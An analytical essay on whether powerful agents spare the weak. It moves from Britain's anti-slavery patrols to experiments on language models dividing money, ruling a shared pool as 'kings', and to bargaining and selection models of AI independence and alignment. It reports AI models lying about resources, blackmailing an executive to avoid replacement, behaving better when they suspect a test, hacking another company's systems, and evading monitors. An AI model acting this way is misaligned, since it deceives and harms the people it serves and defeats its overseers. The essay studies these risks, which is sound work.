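Powerful people have sometimes accepted large losses for the sake of people who could not force them to. In the decades before 1807, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than those of any other country, and Britain dominated world sugar production, which relied on slaves. Parliament banned the British slave trade that year. The government then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades through treaties, payments to other governments and naval patrols off West Africa.

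One estimate is that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year over those sixty years, and that about 5,000 British people died. The figure includes losses to British sugar producers and traders as well as direct spending on the campaign, and the patrols alone cost much less. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) points out that the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit and that the navy kept ships on patrol even during the Crimean War.

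The main rival explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its West Indian plantations were in decline and mattered less to its economy. The New York Review of Books describes his question as whether moral convictions can sometimes prevail over material interests. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still profitable and growing when Parliament acted. In 1805–1806 West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income, which is a lot to risk if money is the only motive.

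Another explanation is that British planters, having lost their own supply of slaves, wanted their competitors in Cuba and Brazil to lose theirs. This may account for some of the support for the patrols. But the patrols continued after 1846, when Parliament hurt those planters by beginning to let in foreign slave-grown sugar on the same terms as colonial sugar. Several politicians proposed ending the patrols. Marginal Revolution reports that Gwee and Tan examined the votes on these proposals and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the trade, explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

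Enslaved people had some leverage. They had won a war in Haiti by 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped to persuade Parliament that slavery was dangerous to maintain. But captives on Portuguese or Brazilian ships could not make British voters pay for naval patrols against the slave trade, and it is hard to explain why those voters did pay unless many people in Britain cared what happened to the captives.

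British concern for enslaved people came late and had limits. British merchants had traded in slaves for well over a century before Quakers and evangelical Christians organised a mass campaign against the trade. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### Language models that divide money

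Researchers have also put language models in the dictator's place. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models from eight companies, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a typical prompt, the researchers told the model to assume it had $10 and decide how to divide it between itself and a participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of this instruction and ran each ten times. They also varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that sets a model's role.

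Most of the models usually split the money equally, whereas people keep more than two thirds on average. When the models did not split it equally, they tended to give away more than half. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception, and somewhat often kept more than half for itself. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did, although the Qwen model it tested contributed less than people to a shared fund.

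Such generosity is hard to interpret. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a $100 prompt that asks for a single whole number and mentions nothing the model could do with the money it keeps. The model loses nothing by typing "5", whereas a person who gives away $5 has $5 less to spend. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may have no self-interest at stake, or may have learned to treat an even split as the safe answer. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on how much some models gave. Gemini, for example, was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". A longer system prompt, such as DeepSeek's, made several models give more.

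A model's generosity toward a weaker party can also depend on that party's opinions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), human participants and models could share 30 cents with a "Person X", who either judged people by group statistics or treated the groups as equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nothing to the first and 15 cents to the second in every trial. The typical human participant made the same distinction, while GPT-4o typically gave 15 cents to both.

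### Language models with power over others

We can infer little about how a model would use power from its equal split of imaginary money. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested models' use of power more directly by adapting an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had run with people. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120. In each of up to twelve rounds, they decide how much to take, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a limit of $120. The group can therefore take $60 a round from a full pool without shrinking it. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good.

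In one version, all four agents move at once, and each can take up to $30. In another, three "peasants" move first under the same limit, and then a "king" sees what they took and can take everything that is left. The king needs nothing from the peasants, because the pool grows back without them. Their only leverage is to take more in the next round.

Borah ran each version five times with each model. In the table, the third column of figures shows the average share of the remaining pool that the king took per round, and the last column shows what it took in the first round.

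| Model | Runs in which the pool lasted, with equals | Runs in which it lasted, with a king | King's average share | King's first taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30% | $17.40 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 42% | $12.60 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 38% | $25.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | $60.00 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% | $28.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 96% | $72.60 |

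Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the pool's survival rate was 73 per cent lower with a king than among equals. The word "king" does not seem to be the cause, because when Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters, GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run and GPT-4o mini still emptied it almost at once.

These kings were harsh, and they also served their own interests poorly. GPT-4o mini's king ended the game in the first round, so its whole group earned about $42, compared with about $953 for GPT-4o's group. Yet in a separate test, the models Borah examined chose a sustainable strategy over a quick grab more than 90 per cent of the time, so they could apparently identify patience as the more profitable strategy. A more capable model might act on this and preserve the pool, as a patient settler keeps the islanders planting, but it might still take most of each year's growth.

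The last round shows why the better-behaved kings held back. Under Borah's scoring, every $3 that an agent takes is worth 1 to it, and every $3 left in the pool is worth 0.75 to each of the four agents, the king and the three peasants. Suppose the peasants leave $75 in the final round. If the king takes all of it, he gets 25 and the peasants get nothing more. If he leaves it, each of the four gets 18.75. So by taking everything he gains 6.25, and the peasants together lose 56.25. In earlier rounds he would also lose the future pool, but in the last round there isn't one. In the runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. An agent that spares others mainly because it will profit later would behave this way, although it may also have cared about them a little.

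Borah describes GPT-4o as the model closest to people because its kings took an average of $17.40 in the first round and human kings took $18.16. But the people played only once, so their restraint can't have come from protecting a future pool, whereas GPT-4o still had eleven rounds to play. The origin of the money also mattered to people in this game, as it did to List's students. Borah reports that human kings took an average of $0.63 when the same money began as the players' private property.

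Matters were worse in a further version, in which the king could announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the peasants decided what to take. In the six models for which Borah reports this, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, which encourages peasants to leave more. Two people also read samples of the models' written reasoning. When GPT-4o was king, they classed 90 per cent of its reasoning as concerned with the group's welfare, but only 50 per cent when the king could lie. Each figure is based on about ten samples, so the percentages are only rough.

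Other experiments give mixed results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents were running out of energy, and each could share with the other or attack it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models never did. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, and the attackers were themselves running out of energy, so the result is more about need than about power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents of unequal ability negotiate for their users, the weaker agent predictably does worse. This may only mean that the stronger agents negotiated well for their users.

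The newest models in Borah's study date from early 2026, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The models in the table differ so much from one another that the newer ones may not behave like any of them.

### Whether the model thinks the stakes are real

All these experiments are also weakened by the possibility that a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with realistic decisions, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop, but takes no position on whether a model treats any of these choices as having real consequences. It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model to treat a choice as real.

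Some evidence suggests that how real a situation appears affects what models do. In the experiment with dwindling energy, GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials under the default prompt but in 17 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a bet involving a donation. The bias fell sharply in almost every model when the researchers added a note that this was an evaluation.

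In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. The executive had power over the model because he was about to shut it down, so the model had something to fear from him. What a model writes about its situation also may not be what drives its behaviour. But in all three experiments the models behaved with less restraint when the situation seemed more real, so good conduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of good conduct outside it.

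### Where human restraint comes from

Human restraint towards the weak has a history that an AI system need not share. People evolved raising helpless children and living in groups, which probably left them able to feel for others who could do nothing in return. Upbringing and custom also affect whom they treat well. In dictator games that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in fifteen societies and reported in 2010, people who bought more of their food in markets tended to give more, as did people who belonged to a world religion. The British campaign against the slave trade depended on decades of preaching, pamphlets and petitions that taught voters to consider the interests of distant strangers.

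Language models have no such ancestors, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to give answers people approve of. This may be why they split money so evenly. Training may give some of them a lasting concern for others, or it may teach them only what a fair answer looks like. To tell these apart, we would have to see how a model treats people when it believes the choice is real and nothing depends on its reputation.

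The human record therefore offers some hope if AI systems can learn to care about people, but little reason to expect that power alone leads to restraint. The students who left a stranger's earnings alone and the voters who paid for the patrols acted on scruples or sympathies that they were powerful enough to ignore. A powerful agent without similar motives would have had no reason to do the same.

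## How far do AI systems depend on people, and what would end that?

Today's AI systems could not keep running for long without people. According to premise 4 of the dependence argument, this will change, and people will then lose their leverage. The timing depends largely on which human contributions software can replace and which require machines that can work in the physical world.

### What people still supply

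| What AI systems need | What people do | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run and repair the factories, and the mines and chemical plants that supply them | Software for much of the design, robots for most of the rest |
| Electricity | Build and maintain power stations and lines, and supply fuel | Software for balancing supply and demand, robots for the rest |
| Data centres | Build them, replace failed parts and maintain the cooling | Mostly robots |
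| Research and engineering | Choose problems, supervise AI agents and check results | Mostly software |
| Legal permission | Allow companies to build and run AI systems, or forbid it | Nothing, but it stops mattering if nobody can enforce a ban |
| Revenue | Pay for AI services and invest in AI companies | Trade among AI systems, or direct control of supplies |

Chips are probably the hardest of these to obtain without people. Chip factories are already highly automated, but technicians install and repair the machines, and the factories rely on suppliers all over the world. Mohseni names two developments that would stop AI systems from depending on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that close the supply chain for computing. To close it, robots would have to produce chips, electricity and more robots, including spare parts. Replacing failed servers would not be enough,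 because the robots' owner would still depend on whoever makes the robots.

A strike can disrupt AI systems much sooner in some of these areas than in others. A gas-fired power station stops soon after its fuel runs out, whereas installed chips can work for years. If 15 per cent of a data centre's remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about 44 per cent of its original computing power after five years. AI systems would therefore have years to find a substitute for striking chip makers.

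AI systems need legal permission to run even if robots do all the work, because a government can close a data centre as long as it can enforce the order. Developers can also refuse to run a system. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers also need revenue from customers to pay for chips, electricity and staff. An AI system that controlled its own mines, factories and power stations could do without customers.

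### How much of its own research does AI do?

Research and engineering mostly need no robots, and people's share of this work is shrinking quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its model Claude's share of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The next level on the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed, is full autonomy, and Claude had not reached it in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

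Anthropic designed this index itself. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff and AI agents carried them out, and separate Claude models judged how automated each kind of task was. A model might overrate the contribution of models like itself, and outsiders cannot check the result without access to the records.

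Even if the figure is right, Anthropic may not need people a quarter less than it did in February. If a machine does nine of the ten steps in collecting pearls and only a diver can do the last, the settler gets no pearls without the diver. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. If people do a tenth of a project at their old pace, doing the rest instantly makes the project at most ten times faster. The people at the bottleneck may have more leverage than before, until software can do their part too.

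People supervise only a small part of what Anthropic's AI agents do. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000. Staff could presumably still stop the agents, but they rely mostly on software to detect when they should.

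Research also needs computing power, so AI systems still depend on the physical supply chain even as software improves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered whether shortages of energy or chips would stall the trend, but thought this unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown.

### Who depends on whom?

A single AI system can depend heavily on people even if AI systems as a group do not. Its developer can retire it, and its customers can switch to a rival. This seriously threatens that system but hardly affects the others, which may even gain from its removal. AI systems as a group could also become independent of people while each still needed other systems to survive. For example, one might design chips, another run the power stations and a third direct the repair robots.

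AI systems could also depend on some people without depending on most. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. These companies and the governments that regulate them therefore have great leverage over AI development. A fisherman in Peru has almost none, unless those who have it care about him or have to listen to him. If an AI system depended only on the people with leverage, that dependence alone would give it no reason to avoid harming everyone else.

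The few people whom AI systems need directly, such as chip engineers, currently depend on many others. The engineers need food, schools and hospitals, and their factories buy from thousands of other firms. But the number of people whom AI systems need could become very small long before it reached zero.

### Institutions that no longer need workers

Governments and companies depend on people too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence is part of why economies and states have served human interests, and that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

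1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also have influence because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
2. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. Competition makes this hard to resist, because companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't.
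4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics.
5. So people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or affect what happens to them.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Farmers and roasters produce coffee, for example, because people who are paid to work can buy it. States have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, and that even autocrats have had to keep some popular support.

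Losing influence could leave people comfortable but unable to direct the economy. It could also leave them unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions.

The argument is weakest in its account of the past. States and landowners who needed labour have often enslaved the labourers, so need led to decent treatment only where people could withhold their work or resist. The evidence on oil states is also disputed, which makes it hard to tell how much political influence people lose when a government stops needing their money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.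 If progress stopped while people still did some essential work, they would keep the leverage that work gives them.

Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) makes a related claim about the people and organisations that control AI. Powerful actors, such as states and large companies, invest in ordinary people because they get taxes or profits in return, and because ordinary people can threaten their hold on power. Once AI supplies the income, the economic reason disappears, as it can in a state funded by oil. On this account, the stronger party would be the owners of AI systems, and ordinary people could be in danger even if those systems did exactly what their owners wanted. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can stop such income from leading to neglect, and give Norway as an example.

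### Will new work keep appearing?

The main economic reply is that people have always found new things to do. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks for people keep appearing, AI systems may continue to depend on people. He cites a 2018 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, automation takes over old tasks while people move into new ones that they do better than machines. Computers replaced many typists, for example, but created work for programmers.

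Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people. It could then learn new tasks as soon as they appeared. Mohseni reports that Restrepo has since found that once computing can do all work, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will always do some tasks better than AI.

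Even if such tasks exist, AI systems may not need anyone to do them. Many parents will want a human teacher however good the software becomes, but AI systems do not need the teacher's lessons. Drago and Laine add that someone has to pay for the school, and those with the money may no longer gain anything by educating children. So new tasks preserve people's leverage over AI systems only if the systems, or those who control them, want the results.

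### Does dependence favour helpful AI?

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine this idea with a mathematical model of natural selection. The model assumes only that some kinds of AI system spread faster than others, not that they plan or care about anything.

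The model divides AI systems into lineages, such as a family of models with the same training and infrastructure. Each generation lasts for one cycle of training and use. In each generation, some copies in a lineage are aligned, meaning they spend part of their resources on a service to people. The rest are self-directed and spend all their resources on producing more copies. Occasionally a failure, such as a hardware fault or an energy shortage, hits all the copies at once. People then restore some of them, and the lineage may be able to restore others by itself.

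Dependence on people does not by itself favour aligned copies. If people restore failed copies however they behaved, self-directed copies get the same help and have more resources for copying in ordinary times. Aligned copies may make people richer and better at repairs, but their rivals benefit equally. So even though all lineages need people, selection favours those that do nothing for them.

The result can change if people are more likely to restore copies that have helped them. Alignment then works like insurance, because a lineage gives up some growth in ordinary times to be sure of help after a failure. This can be worthwhile because growth compounds. A lineage that grows by half in each of ten generations but loses every copy in the eleventh has no copies left from which to grow again.

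Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, and *r* is the difference between these, 2*s* − 1. Finally, let *h* be the lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by people's. If people help only after failures and *s* is above one half, selection favours a lineage in which the share of aligned copies is

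*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*,

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The table applies the formula to a case that Lo and Zhao use, with *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10.

| How accurately people target help (*s*) | Lineage's own restoration relative to people's (*h*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
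| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |

In this case, alignment disappears well before AI systems can repair themselves as well as people can. People could preserve more alignment by also rewarding aligned copies in ordinary times. If the extra reward makes up for the disadvantage a copy has from being aligned, selection favours lineages that are entirely aligned.

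A lineage can also use its resources to repair itself. Suppose that each unit of resources it uses to serve people brings it 10 units of restoration after a failure. Once a unit used for self-repair brings more than 10, selection favours lineages that devote nothing to serving people. Dependence can also weaken without new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration while the number of copies keeps growing, each copy can expect less help, and eventually the help does not justify the resources needed to get it.

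People might also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, each person does better by leaving it to somebody else.

Even with some alignment, people may not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it. They ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same position and differed only in when failures happened. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. They describe one of the other simulations, in which the human population declined towards zero while the number of AI copies kept rising.

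In the model, AI lineages that cannot repair themselves at all never drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, they can do less repair, and failures then reduce the number of AI copies and the harm they do. This result gives Butler some support, but dependence on people protects them only from extinction, and a great many could die before the AI population collapsed.

People can try to control which AI systems spread by limiting the copying of those they judge self-directed. But if they sometimes misjudge, a heavy penalty can favour copies that only look helpful or that escape inspection. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, copies that really serve people win out only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. The effects of control also may not last. If alignment takes 5 per cent of a copy's resources, and people stop both penalising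 self-directed copies and favouring aligned ones, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8 per cent of its former value over 50 AI generations. That is roughly one human generation.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because quantities such as the capacity for self-repair are hard to estimate. It also matters who restarts the systems after a failure. In practice, the company that owns the computers decides, and it has most reason to restart the systems that earn it money. Even a choice that perfectly served the company's purposes could favour systems that harm everyone else.

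## How much alignment is needed once dependence is gone?

If people lose their leverage over AI systems, only the systems' alignment protects people. The dependence argument says that AI systems must be "sufficiently" aligned, which could mean that they care about little besides human welfare or that they slightly prefer people to stay alive. Mohseni's formal model supports the more demanding reading, at least for systems with insatiable goals, meaning goals that more resources always advance. Paul Christiano's argument that it takes very little to keep people alive supports the less demanding reading.

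### The model

Mohseni imagines people and AI dividing one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less than the last, and the payoff never reaches 1. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.632. AI then raises *s*. If *s* reaches 10, people need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before, since 10 × 0.1 = 1.

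The AI has a goal of its own, such as making paperclips, and its capability *k* is the output it can get from a full unit of resources. It works at this rate only if people get enough of the resources to sustain their labour and institutions, say a share of 0.05. If they get less, it works at only a fraction θ of that rate, where θ is the AI's independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

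The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to the human payoff, and it gives the remaining 1 − α to its own goal. The two sides agree on a division using a version of Nash's bargaining rule that favours the side with more bargaining power, which here includes advantages such as patience and speed.

### Bargaining with an AI that does not care

Suppose α is 0, *k* is 100 and θ is 0.6. Without people the AI would produce 60 units, so it gains from any deal that sustains human work and gives people less than 0.4 of the resources. People need more than 0.1. A share of 0.25 leaves both sides above their baselines, since the AI produces 75 units and people get a payoff of about 0.92. If θ rises to 0.95, the AI can produce 95 units alone but fewer than 90 after giving people more than 0.1 of the resources, so no division leaves both sides above their baselines.

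In general, such a division exists only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of the share that restores people's old welfare and the share that sustains their work. Here the limit is 0.9. Making the AI more capable does not change this limit, because it multiplies what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with people by the same amount. A highly capable AI may therefore still have something to gain from people if it cannot make its own chips, while a much less capable one that can make them may not.

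Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would cost them half their old payoff, leaving about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer them just the 0.05 that keeps them working, which gives them a payoff of 0.39. They accept, although they are much worse off than before AI. This can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Similarly, the settler leaves the islanders just enough food to keep farming.

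Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share, but only to 1 − θ, because no system will give up more than human cooperation is worth to it. When independence (θ) is 0.99, that share is one hundredth. Comparative advantage has the same limit in this model, since what people add to the AI's output has to be worth more than the tenth of resources they require.

People can also gain from being able to hurt the AI. Let γ be the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose in a conflict. With a fully independent AI, people can get a deal that restores their old welfare only if γ is greater than the share of resources they need. If *k* is 100 and people can destroy 15 units of output, γ is 0.15, and the AI would rather give them 12 per cent of the resources than fight. If *k* rises to 1,000 and the damage stays at 15 units, γ falls to 0.015 and the deal is no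 longer worthwhile for the AI. If the AI still partly depends on people, both kinds of leverage count, and 1 − θ + γ has to exceed the share people need. A peace that rests only on threats is not mutualism in Mohseni's sense, since the AI would do better if people had never existed.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Now suppose that the AI is fully independent and that people cannot hurt it. Everything it leaves to people reduces its own output. To give them a tenth of the resources, it gives up 0.1*k* units, and the human payoff rises from nothing to 0.632. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if

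α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × 0.1*k*,

which means that α must be greater than 0.1*k*/(0.1*k* + 0.632).

This minimum applies under any bargaining rule. An AI that dictates the terms needs to care somewhat more, because it stops giving people resources when the next bit would be worth more to it as paperclips. It gives them a tenth only if α is at least about *k*/(*k* + 3.68), where 3.68 is the rate at which the human payoff is still rising when people have a tenth.

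| Capability (*k*) | Output the AI gives up | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI dictates terms | α needed if it dictates terms and *s* equals *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

These figures depend on the units in which we measure the AI's output, so they don't mean that an AI with a capability of 100 has to be "94 per cent aligned" in any ordinary sense. If we count paperclips in boxes of a hundred, *k* falls from 100 to 1 and the minimum α from 0.94 to 0.14, though the AI's behaviour is exactly the same. Mohseni warns about this, and claims only that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever fixed units we choose.

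That claim depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. The AI must have an open-ended goal, and the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people get from one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives some support to the first condition. It contrasts a goal like maximising pleasure, which has no limits in time or space, with one like having fun tonight, and argues that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

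The second part is less certain. In the last column of the table, human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. People then need a shrinking share, the AI always gives up one unit of output, and the required alignment stays at 0.73. Mohseni accepts this but replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far.

It also matters how the AI becomes more capable. Suppose it spreads to other planets and acquires a thousand times as many resources, but gets no better at using them. Its total possible output rises a thousandfold, and the share of its resources that people need falls a thousandfold, so it gives up as many paperclips for their sake as before. The required alignment does not change. But if the AI learns to make a thousand times as many paperclips from each joule, and people still need as many joules, it has to give up a thousand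 times as many paperclips. In this model, then, the most worrying AI is one that keeps finding better uses for the energy people live on.

### Is a sliver of care enough?

Christiano starts from a guess that an AI would gain at most about a billionth more resources by killing everyone. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. He also thought that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that built it, because preferences form in messy ways. People are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, and he thought they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want.

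We can put Christiano's argument into Mohseni's formula. Suppose the most the AI can get from its goal is always 1, however capable it becomes, and people need a trillionth of the resources. The AI then gives up a trillionth of what it could have and raises the human payoff by 0.632, so an α of about 1.6 trillionths is enough. At a *k* of a trillion, the same formula requires an α of at least 0.61.

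The two arguments therefore differ mainly in how the payoff changes as the AI grows more capable. In Christiano's version, a trillionth of the resources is always worth a trillionth of everything the AI could achieve. In Mohseni's, the same resources yield ever more paperclips, each worth as much to the AI as the last, while the human payoff never exceeds 1, so the weight on human welfare matters less and less in comparison.

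To choose between these versions, we would have to know how an AI's care works. Some people give away a fixed share of their income every year, whatever else they could buy with it. Others compare each gift with its alternatives. A commenter on the LessWrong forum gave an example of why the second kind of care may achieve nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than buying an apple one time in a hundred.

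The AI in Mohseni's model cares in this second way. If *k* is 100 and *s* is 10, the first bit of resources can add to the AI's own output at a rate of 100 or to the human payoff at a rate of 10. If the AI dictates the terms and people would be left with nothing in a conflict, it gives them nothing unless α is above 0.91. Defenders of the small-care argument reply that caring often works more like a budget. Few people would exterminate an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even though the galaxy has far more resources. Nobody knows which kind of care training tends to produce, so neither side can assume that its kind is the normal one.

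Mohseni tested how much the required alignment depends on whether the value of the AI's output grows with its capability. He drew 16,384 combinations of capability, independence, bargaining power and the other quantities, and solved each one with and without that growth. About 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more with the growth, and none did without it. For the combinations in which people were weakest, removing the growth lowered the median requirement from 0.98 to 0.51. He points out that these results reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

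An alignment of 0.51 is still much more than a sliver. In these runs, people always needed at least a hundredth of all resources, whereas Christiano supposes they need about a billionth or less. Mohseni also uses a different standard from Christiano, asking whether people would be at least as well off as before AI rather than whether they would survive.

Suppose again that *s* is 10, that the most the AI can get from its goal is 1, and that it dictates the terms. With an α of 0.1, it gives people about one hundredth of the resources. Their payoff is 0.1, about a sixth of what it used to be. They might survive, but the AI would need an α of about 0.21 to leave them as well off as before. Requiring only survival helps much less if the value of the AI's output grows with *k*. At a *k* of 100, the AI needs an α of 0.91 to give people anything and 0.96 to restore their old welfare, and both figures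 approach 1 as *k* rises. So the small-care argument fails for an insatiable goal of the kind Mohseni describes, even if mere survival is enough.

People may also want to keep control of the AI, which can be much harder for it to grant than food and energy. Mohseni extends the model to people who value being able to correct the AI and would not give up that ability completely for any amount of material comfort. Let *c* be the weight they put on control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and *g* how well the AI's goal is being met, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people stay above their baseline only if α is at least ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*).

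Suppose *c* is 0.25 and *g* is 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people would correct the AI, α must be at least 0.29. If the chance is 50 per cent, α must be at least 0.67. The more effective people's oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. This requirement does not grow with capability, and it applies even if the AI's goal is satiable. An AI that cares only slightly about people might feed everyone and still disable the off switch.

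### What would the AI care about?

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But he doubts humans would benefit, because the AI might prefer an improved version of them. He compares this to people deciding to preserve nature but then redesigning it to end the suffering of wild animals. He thinks getting a very capable AI to care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

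Christiano answered that kindness is usually less clumsy than this. If we were trying to help some creatures and they told us our help was as bad as being murdered, most of us would try something else. An AI that understood people well could do the same, and would not need a complete theory of human welfare to avoid killing them. Soares was partly persuaded and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them.

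Another participant asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind would not also be one-trillionth cruel. Christiano thought spite was less likely, since an AI would gain little from it in training. But an AI that wanted the Earth for a particular purpose, such as a giant data centre, might give up far more than a trillionth of its resources to get it.

Christiano seems right that nobody can be confident that an AI would care about people less than one part in a trillion. But a preference that weak protects people only if the AI has no stronger reason to harm them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes the possibility of such slight care seriously, and still estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

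### Whether alignment would last

Care for people is a disadvantage to an AI if systems that keep more resources spread faster. Mohseni compares an aligned variant that leaves people a tenth of its resources with a misaligned variant that keeps everything. Monitors sometimes catch the misaligned variant and take away part of what it has. Inspectors can play this role, and so can developers who retire a bad model or customers who leave it. The misaligned variant spreads if the expected penalty is smaller than the share the aligned one gives away.

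Suppose a misaligned variant loses half its resources when monitors catch it. If they catch it 30 per cent of the time, it loses 15 per cent on average, which is more than the aligned variant gives away, so the misaligned variant dies out. If it gets better at hiding and monitors catch it only 15 per cent of the time, its average loss falls to 7.5 per cent, which is less than the aligned variant gives away, so it spreads.

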